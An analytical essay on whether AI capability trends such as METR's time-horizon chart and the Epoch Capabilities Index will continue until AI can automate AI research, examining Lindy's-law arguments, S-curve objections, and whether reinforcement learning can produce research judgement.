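# Whether AI Capability Trends Will Continue as Far as Automated AI Research, and Who Bears the Burden of Proof

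## What the capability curves measure and what is being extrapolated

AI capability trends are measurements of how well AI systems perform, plotted against the systems' release dates. Several of these measurements have risen steadily for years. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, publishes the best-known one. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is slowing down or speeding up.

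Many readers treat the chart as a forecast. If the line keeps its present slope, AI systems will within a few years complete tasks that take a skilled person months, and AI research consists of such tasks. In automated AI research, AI systems pick a question, run the experiments and decide from the results what to try next, with little or no human help. This produces better AI, which could then do the next round of research faster, a loop called recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts the full loop less than a year away. The usual reply is that every exponential turns into an S-curve, in which growth starts fast, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes the more modest point that nobody knows whether the curves will keep going.

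The argument is about the future shape of a line, so it matters a good deal what the vertical axis stands for.

### Why a percentage has to flatten

Most tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions scored from 0 to 100 per cent. Scores on a benchmark that starts out hard and ends up easy will therefore follow an S-curve over time, however the underlying technology progresses. Once the best models score near the top, their scores no longer show which is better, a problem known as saturation. This happens within years or even months of a benchmark's release, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper also points out that the same problem exists at the bottom of the scale. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. At the top of the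 scale, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both score very highly on WinoGrande, a far easier test.

So a flat line on a single benchmark is no evidence that AI progress has slowed. Testing for a slowdown requires a scale with no built-in maximum. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two attempts at such a scale.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced METR's method, which measures the length of the tasks a model gets right rather than how many it gets right. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

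The first step is to time people. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take about a second. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data should be converted from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulation thirtyfold by writing custom code for graphics chips. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.

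These people started each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An "eight-hour task" on the chart may therefore take someone who knows the project a morning or less.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Each agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. METR runs each agent several times per task and scores the results automatically.

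Next comes the fit. Agents succeed at nearly all the very short tasks and fail at most of the very long ones, and METR draws a smooth curve through the successes and failures in between. For one agent, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where p(t) is the probability that the agent completes a task which takes people time t, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The remaining symbol, h, is the time horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is roughly five times shorter.

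This number measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

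The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date. On a logarithmic axis each doubling has the same height, so growth by a constant factor per year appears as a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found a nearly straight line from 2019 to early 2025, with h doubling about every seven months. They extended the line and projected that h would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

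### The series so far

The series starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which could complete only tasks a few seconds long, and METR had to write a special set of very short tasks to measure models of that generation. The table starts with GPT-4. The first five rows come from METR's January revision (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The last row is a May 2026 measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

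| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
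| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The January figures for the newest models are a little high. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

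The pace has picked up since the original paper. In the January revision, the doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161), and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this speedup came from the change in tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

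Small differences in doubling time compound fast. Doubling every seven months, the old pace, means growth of about 3.3 times a year, compared with about ten times at the recent pace of 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month takes two doublings, or a bit over seven months at the recent pace and about fourteen at the old one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the old one.

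The slope seems more reliable than the individual points. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. A plausible systematic error in the human times, however, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

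### Where the hard tasks ran out

The time horizon has no maximum, but every set of tasks has a maximum length. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model passes nearly all of them, METR can conclude only that its time horizon is beyond the longest tasks, with little data to set an upper bound.

This happened in the first half of 2026. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took 16 hours. The extra tasks helped for a while, lowering the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Within weeks, though, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and in May it added a notice to its chart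 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The measurement for Mythos Preview is an example, with an interval from one working day to more than a week.

When a percentage benchmark saturates, scores level off and progress seems to stop, whereas when METR's suite saturates, the time-horizon estimate becomes less certain, mostly on the upper side, and more sensitive to small modelling choices. Neither effect is evidence that AI itself is slowing down. An estimate far above the length of the longest tasks is also only weak evidence of acceleration, and the new tasks in the November update are the proper remedy.

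### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, takes another way around the ceiling. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps the ordinary percentage benchmarks and joins them together. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a single difficulty, both on the same scale, and that the two produce the score:

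score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises its score to 73%. For a model already three units above the benchmark's difficulty, the same gain raises the score only from 95% to 98%, which would be easy to mistake for stagnation. Solving the formula for C gives a one-unit gain in both cases.

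Overlap does the joining. If one model took both an easy test and a hard one, its two scores reveal how far apart the tests are, and a 2020 model that took only the easy test can then share a scale with a 2025 model that took only the hard one. The published fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduced them best. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by reference to WinoGrande. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The index that Epoch publishes uses the same method with larger numbers.)

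The fit does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is much the same finding as METR's exponential. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures for models that had both, and found that a model with capability C has a time horizon of approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. Adding a fixed amount to C therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 each year, doubling roughly every four months. They extended the line three years, to October 2028, and arrived at a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30.

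Like METR, the index depends on a supply of hard tests. Most models still score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the curve is flat, so the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to estimate. The single number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the AECI, which used to rise in a straight line, has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can only partly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According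 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a similar trend in a narrower measure, the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models performed well above both trends.

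### What kind of task the curves contain

All these measures are weighted towards work that a computer can mark. This is partly for convenience, but it also matches how companies now train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. The method works best where scoring is automatic and inexpensive, as when a program is run against tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and contrasts them with work in which success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, such as choosing a new research direction.

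The curves are therefore strongest as evidence about the kind of work that current training improves most directly. Whether they carry over to the rest of research is in dispute, and figures from inside the companies are a reason for caution about reading "a working week" literally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate doubled in seven months, but from a much lower base than one would expect from METR's chart. It also varied a lot by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

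### The two formulas

An exponential curve for the time horizon is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H(t) is the horizon at time t, H₀ the horizon at the starting date, and T the doubling time. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, is

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate at the outset, and t₀ the inflection point, at which H has reached half of K and stops steepening. (The logistic function has already appeared twice, but there it turned a model's ability into a success rate. Here it describes ability over time, and the first use is no evidence for the second.)

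Well before t₀, the two formulas give nearly the same numbers. The logistic curve's proportional growth rate is r(1 − H/K), so it grows at 99% of its initial rate at a hundredth of the ceiling, and still at 90% at a tenth of the ceiling. On METR's logarithmic chart, it looks like a straight line that flattens late. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because it sees no slowdown in the data so far, and without a slowdown, tiny changes in the early points produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

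### What "indefinitely" can mean

Marcus objects that nothing in METR's graph proves that more money will continue the trends "indefinitely". Taken literally, this is true, because no physical quantity grows forever. But a forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2028 doesn't need to predict whether the trends will last until 2060. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, held for more than 50 years, and knowing that it had to end someday didn't help anyone predict chips ten years ahead.

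The forecast requires that the curve keep rising until it reaches R, the level of capability at which AI systems can do AI research. Even an S-shaped curve will reach R if its ceiling K is above R, so the sceptics are right about automated research only if K is below R.

Someone who argues from S-curves has to say roughly where the ceiling is, because a distant ceiling barely changes the date when the curve reaches R. Suppose, for illustration, that R is a horizon of one working month, and that a logistic curve and an exponential share the same early course, with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months. If the logistic curve's ceiling is one working year, or twelve times R, it crosses R about two weeks after the exponential. If the ceiling is only 10% above R, the delay is about a year, and if the ceiling is below R, the logistic curve never crosses it.

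The other side's argument also has a gap, because nobody has measured R, and it may not be a point on METR's axis. If research depends on judgement that the tasks barely sample, AI systems could reach a horizon of a month, or a year, on well-specified software work and still fall short of R. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that even within the existing suite, equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

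## The case for assuming that the trend continues

Wherever R lies, the forecast depends on the curve keeping roughly its present slope until it reaches R. The best-known argument for assuming that it will is Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a reply to people who respond to every AI chart by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. Alexander agrees that they do, but objects that these people don't say when, which anyone forecasting the next three years needs to know.

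He sees two ways to estimate how long a trend will last. Someone who understands the process behind it can model that process and work out when it will reach its limits, while anyone else should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. AI capabilities have been climbing steeply for about seven years, so by this rule they have an even chance of climbing for another seven and only a 22% chance of stopping within two.

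### Flattening called too early

Alexander argues against trusting one's sense that a curve is about to bend by listing forecasts that wrongly predicted a bend. The first is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's data in early 2026, shortly before a new model overshot it. He also gives two examples from outside AI. In countries with falling birth rates, he writes, the United Nations keeps projecting that the fall will slow, but the rates keep falling as before. And in a chart he takes from the researcher Auke Hoekstra, each year's forecast shows new solar installations levelling off, while the actual figure keeps growing. (Astral Codex Ten credits these forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency.)

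Both outside cases are more complicated than they look. The Agency has long said that its scenarios work out the consequences of stated policies and are not forecasts, which excuses some of the error. Anyone who extended the solar curve in 2012 also had a known mechanism to support the projection, because panel prices fell by around a fifth each time cumulative production doubled, and cheaper panels sold better. The decline in birth rates did eventually stop in South Korea, at 0.72 children per woman in 2023, and the rate has risen a little since. Alexander mentions South Korea himself, and adds that birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

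The bigger problem is that Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong. Nobody keeps a similar list of trends that flattened about when people said they would. The clock speed of computer processors rose for decades, then stalled in the mid-2000s at three to four gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. The number of components on a chip kept doubling. An engineer who predicted in 2005 that both trends were ending would have been right about clock speed but badly wrong about the number of components.

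Forecasters have also expected AI to progress faster than it did. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of two to four hours, depending on the version of the task suite. Alexander's cases support a narrow conclusion: a feeling that growth has gone on long enough is poor evidence that it is about to stop.

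### When somebody understands the process

Epidemics are the textbook example of exponential growth whose slowdown people can calculate in advance. Infections grow exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible, then slow as fewer people are left to infect. In the simplest model, if each infected person would pass the virus to three others in a population with no immunity, the number of people ill at one time peaks when a third of the population is still susceptible. Someone who knows how fast the infection spreads and how long people stay infectious can calculate when the peak will come while cases still appear to be growing exponentially.

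Alexander thinks a well-informed person could have predicted where the airspeed record would level off. The record rose through three or four successively better generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its physical limits. A good engineer could have worked out that the last generation would top out at about 3,500 km/h, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor.

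Alexander describes forecasters' knowledge of AI as patchy. They know how data centres work and what they cost, but they're less sure how long researchers will keep finding new kinds of training data when the old ones run out. And nobody can explain the scaling laws, the regular relationships between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance, so nobody can be sure they will continue to hold.

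Some people model the process anyway. According to Alexander, they expect companies to be able to scale up at the current rate for another few years, and perhaps faster after that if AI speeds up its own development. A few years is less than the seven that Lindy's law gives. Someone who uses the law instead of a model may therefore be more confident in the trend than the modellers are, even though the law is usually presented as the humble option for people who distrust elaborate models.

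### Where the 22% comes from

The statistics behind Lindy's law, as Alexander uses it, go back to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott started from the idea that our location in the universe is probably ordinary, because few places are special. He applied this to time, reasoning that someone who comes across something with a beginning and an end has probably not arrived in its first or last moments.

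Let t be the thing's age when the observer arrives, and T its total lifespan, which the observer doesn't know. If the moment of arrival is random, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which is the same as t/T being at most t/(t + s). So

P(lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more. The probability falls to one half when the additional time equals the trend's current age, so this trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

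Alexander illustrates the idea with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, according to a sign beside it, so under the formula its chance of erupting in the next hour is about one in 877 million. The other erupted ten minutes ago, so its chance is 60/70, or 86%.

Gott himself preferred to give a range. Excluding the first and last 2.5% of the lifespan leaves a 95% chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. *Longevity of the human spaceflight program* (Gott, 2007) restates the rule in this form. The rule gives humanity, which he took to be about 200,000 years old, a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years, and it gives the seven-year-old AI trend a remaining life of between nine weeks and 273 years. Such a range is useless for planning, and the 22% comes from the same formula.

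Alexander also states the law loosely when he writes that a process will continue "on average" about as long as it has already. Under Gott's formula, seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite because the probability of very long lifespans falls too slowly. The formula belongs to a family called Pareto distributions, in which the chance that a process of age t lasts s more years is t/(t + s) raised to some power a. Gott's version has a = 1. For the mean remaining life to equal the present age, as "on average" literally requires, a has to be 2. The chance of an end within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median falls to just under three years. Alexander does say that he is assuming a Pareto distribution, and adds that he doesn't know what this even means in the case of AI.

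### Does the rule work?

In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports testing his formula on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 by waiting to see how long each would stay in office. With one case still open, the 95% range had proved correct for 94.55% of the others, which works out at 295 out of 312.

This test is easier to pass than it sounds. For a leader who had been in office for four years, the prediction counted as correct if they lasted between five more weeks and 156 more years. Gott's sample was also everyone in office on one arbitrary day, some of whom had just arrived and some of whom were about to leave, and the formula should hold almost automatically for a group like that. His result doesn't show whether the formula works for a particular leader about whom we know other things. Gott himself needed other knowledge to get his result, since he assumed that nobody still in office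 would serve past the age of 100.

The physicist Carlton Caves made the general objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He found a grain of truth in Gott's proposal but rejected the universal predictive power that Gott claimed for it. For example, the formula gives a twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, but only someone who knew nothing about dogs would bet on that at even odds. Applying the formula at a known age amounts to assuming beforehand that a lifespan of one to ten years is as likely as one of ten to a hundred, or of a hundred to a thousand, which is absurd for dogs.

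So Lindy's law suits only things with no known limit. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody could show that the AI trend must end within five years. If everything else in the calculation stayed the same, the chance that the trend ends within two years would rise from 22% to 53%, and the median time remaining would fall from seven years to less than two. People who expect money or electricity to run short around 2030 claim to have roughly this kind of knowledge, but about the inputs to AI. Nobody has identified a maximum for capability itself comparable to a dog's natural lifespan.

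The estimate also depends on the choice of t. Alexander counts from 2019, the conventional start of "the scaling era", though he calls the convention somewhat arbitrary. Counting from 2010, his date for modern deep learning, would lower the two-year figure to 11%. Counting from a later date would weaken his argument, and his own description of the rule gives a reason to do so. He says it estimates the time until a trend *changes shape* from the time since it last did so.

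Growth in METR's trend sped up around 2024. If the current trend began in the middle of that year, it is two and a half years old and the chance of another change within two years is 44%. If it began in October 2025, when METR found a bend in Anthropic's internal index, the chance is 63%.

But the change could be upwards, as the recent ones were, and the formula doesn't distinguish between directions. If up and down are equally likely, the chance of a slowdown is half of the 44%, or 22%, which by coincidence is Alexander's figure again. A slowdown is also less severe than a plateau. If the doubling time went back to seven months, that would count as a change of shape, but the horizon would still more than triple every year.

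Another weakness is the assumption that people look at a trend at a random moment. They tend to notice trends that have already gone up a long way. When METR published its chart in March 2025, the trend it showed was already six years old. Suppose that trends attract attention only in the second half of their lives. A seven-year-old trend then has at most seven years left, with a median of two years and four months. The chance that it ends within two years is 44%.

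It is hard to tell how strong this effect is for AI, because some people were watching early. Researchers at OpenAI described scaling laws in 2020. If they had applied Gott's formula to a trend that was then a year old, they would have given it a 14% chance of lasting until 2026, which it did. One success at those odds proves little about the rule, but it shows how much the estimate depends on when someone applies the formula.

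### When one method stalls and another takes over

Many critics of AI forecasts think that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will never amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They conclude that AGI is a long way off because it would need a new paradigm. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a new paradigm, but disputes that this makes it a long way off.

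Alexander asks how big an invention is missing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from LLMs. Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. Alexander treats each view as an estimate of how far back in the field's history researchers would have to go, and applies Lindy's law to the time since then. When he wrote, the transformer, the 2017 design on which LLMs are based, was nine years old, and modern deep learning was sixteen.

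The chance that a successor arrives within s years is s/(t + s). This reaches one quarter when s is a third of t, which is three years for an invention on the scale of the transformer and a little over five for one on the scale of deep learning. It reaches one half when s equals t, which is nine and sixteen years. By this reasoning, even someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end should see a 25% chance that the missing piece will be found in the next three to five years. Alexander points out that this is about as long as people who believe in LLMs think AGI will take.

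The same formula gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 27 years in one case and 48 in the other. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes a long wait, the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the rule in 1970 would have estimated a 50% chance of a successor by 1973.

He thinks the rule is too slow for present conditions because, although discoveries may get harder to make, the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will soon add to it. He also argues that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company that found a better method in 2030 could train a very large model with it almost at once.

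Alexander ends with the stronger claim that the trend would outlast LLMs. The leading companies have no reason to gamble on anything else while LLMs still turn extra computing power into better results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which growth resumes from where it left off. On this view, the overall trend is a better guide to the future than the fate of any one technology.

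Lindy's law does not support Alexander's "few months". Under the law, a company whose progress stalled today would face a median wait of nine years for an invention as important as the transformer. Alexander's claim is about how companies behave and what they have in reserve, so it needs evidence about those things, and there is a little. The last entry on his list, from 2024, is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and so uses more computing power on a hard question. METR's curve got steeper around then, with no pause. But the new models were still LLMs, so the episode is good evidence that companies can improve a method that works, and weaker evidence that they can replace one that has failed.

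Successor technologies don't always take over, as the airspeed record shows. By 1965 the record had been rising for almost sixty years, and Gott's formula would have given the trend a 97% chance of lasting at least two more years. The record has risen by only about 6% since then, and nobody has broken it since 1976. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at more than 7,000 km/h in 1967, but rocket planes were no use to airlines and little use to air forces. The record levelled off mainly because too few customers wanted faster aircraft. AI companies have plenty of customers, so they would surely pay to search for the next method, but they might not find it.

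### One extrapolation, worked through

Suppose that the trend does hold. The time it takes to get from a horizon H₀ to a target R is

time = T × log₂(R / H₀)

where T is now the doubling time and the logarithm counts the doublings. Take one working month, 167 hours, as the target. From the 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the distance is 3.4 doublings. That takes about 12 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and about 24 at the old one of seven, which gives spring 2027 or spring 2028.

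The November update from Kinniment and colleagues allows a later starting point. Faisal reports a working week for the newest models, which is about 40 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's capability index. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the target is 2.1 doublings away, which gives a date of summer 2027 at the recent pace and early 2028 at the old one. METR's original projection for the same target was late 2028 to early 2031. Even the old pace now gives an earlier date than that range, because the faster growth of the past two years has moved the starting point.

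We can't measure the speed of progress from the step from 16 hours to 40. METR's interval for the earlier figure ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so there may have been more than two doublings between the two figures, or none.

Errors in the starting point change the forecast date relatively little. If the horizons are 2.3 times too high, the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the date moves back by about four months at the recent pace and eight at the old one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% moves it back by about eight months at the recent pace and sixteen at the old one. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even a starting point a hundred times lower adds only 6.6 doublings, or two years at the recent pace and just under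 four at the old one.

This argument is the extrapolators' best answer to the complaint that benchmarks overstate what models can do. If benchmarks overstate only the level of the curve, the predicted capabilities arrive later than forecast. Naam accepts the arithmetic but disputes the growth rate, and adjusting the starting point can't correct a wrong growth rate. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing far shorter tasks in real research than on the benchmark, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks has also grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts.

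The recent pace has to hold for only 7.4 more months to get from 40 hours to the target. The table gives the chance that it holds that long under Gott's formula and under each of the less favourable assumptions above, next to the two-year figures.

| Assumption | Trend ends or changes within two years | Trend holds for 7.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's formula, trend seven years old | 22% | 92% |
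| "On average" taken literally (a = 2) | 40% | 84% |
| People notice trends only in the second half of their lives | 44% | 84% |
| A known limit ends the trend within five years | 53% | 81% |
| Clock restarts in mid-2024 | 44% | 80% |
| Clock restarts in October 2025 | 63% | 65% |

The objections to Lindy's law therefore matter much less over months than over years. On any of these assumptions, a horizon of one working month on METR's tasks is likely in 2027 or soon after, provided the starting value and doubling time are about right. Automated research may need a much longer horizon. If R is a hundred times further along the same axis, the recent pace has to last for about 31 months. The chance of that is 73% if we count the trend from 2019, as Alexander does, and 49% if we count from mid-2024.

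## The case that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman research judgement

Automated research may also need what researchers call research taste, a kind of judgement that METR's tasks barely sample. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and separates it from implementation, which is writing, debugging and running code. Taste affects the speed of progress because experiments use scarce computing power. A researcher who needs half as much computing power to reach the same result has in effect doubled the lab's hardware.

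On one view, taste is a skill like any other, and enough training will produce it. Many people instead expect AI to take over implementation and leave taste to humans. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He expects this to make good ideas more valuable without making the models very different in nature.

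### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the gains reinforcement learning has already brought in mathematics and programming. Scoring models on their results was enough to give them some ability to identify approaches worth trying, without anyone having to write down what makes a line of proof promising.

Research choices have outcomes too, such as whether a new training method beats the old one or whether other researchers build on a paper. So a company could have a model choose between research directions, carry out its choice, and use the result as the score, or reward.

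A model could also get far more practice than a person. Someone who makes one serious research bet a month for 40 years makes 480 of them, and often waits a long time to learn how each turned out. A model could make that many in a single round of training.

In the last step, a model that has learned to tell good proposals from bad ones can score the next model's proposals, which takes far fewer resources than running the experiments. The next model can then judge its successor's proposals. If each judge is better than the last, research taste need not stop at the human level.

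None of this requires models to learn as efficiently as people. A model that needs a thousand times as many bets to learn the same lesson will still learn more than a person if it gets a million times as many. But this requires a large supply of bets with trustworthy scores, which the chain of judges can't provide by itself. If the first judge overrates fashionable topics, the next model learns to propose them, and a judge built from that model will probably share the fault, which only results from outside the chain can correct.

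### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be sceptical of this kind of training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described companies laboriously teaching models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that if these companies were close to a human-like learner, the whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes was doomed.

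A year later, Patel (2026) had changed his mind about the timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade him. In his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

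Patel quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

He then argues that the missing abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a conjecture is useful mainly for the theory people develop while working on it. AI companies want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they care little why. Working through a long list of conjectures would do little for mathematics, but he thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable. His example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already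 identified attention, its central mechanism, as a better way to pass information along a text. On this view, a system that was persistent enough and knew enough about neighbouring fields would have found it sooner.

This is an argument both that training will give models taste and that AI research needs less taste than researchers like to think. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. If Patel is right about the second, a model with mediocre judgement and a very large number of attempts might be enough.

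In a reply to the essay, Cindy Wu objected that climbing towards a metric is the easy part, and that most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into metrics a model can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good metrics already exist. One is held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training data. He also suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He points out that improvements found on one narrow test have tended to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers built the transformer to beat existing translation systems, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

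The reply works better for some decisions than others. Held-out loss is an excellent score for a change to the architecture or the data, but a lab can't use it to decide which of two alignment projects to fund, or whether to drop a line of work that has shown nothing for six months. Even for architectures, the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because a good loss in a small training run only suggests that the change will help in a large one and doesn't settle the question the way a proof checker does.

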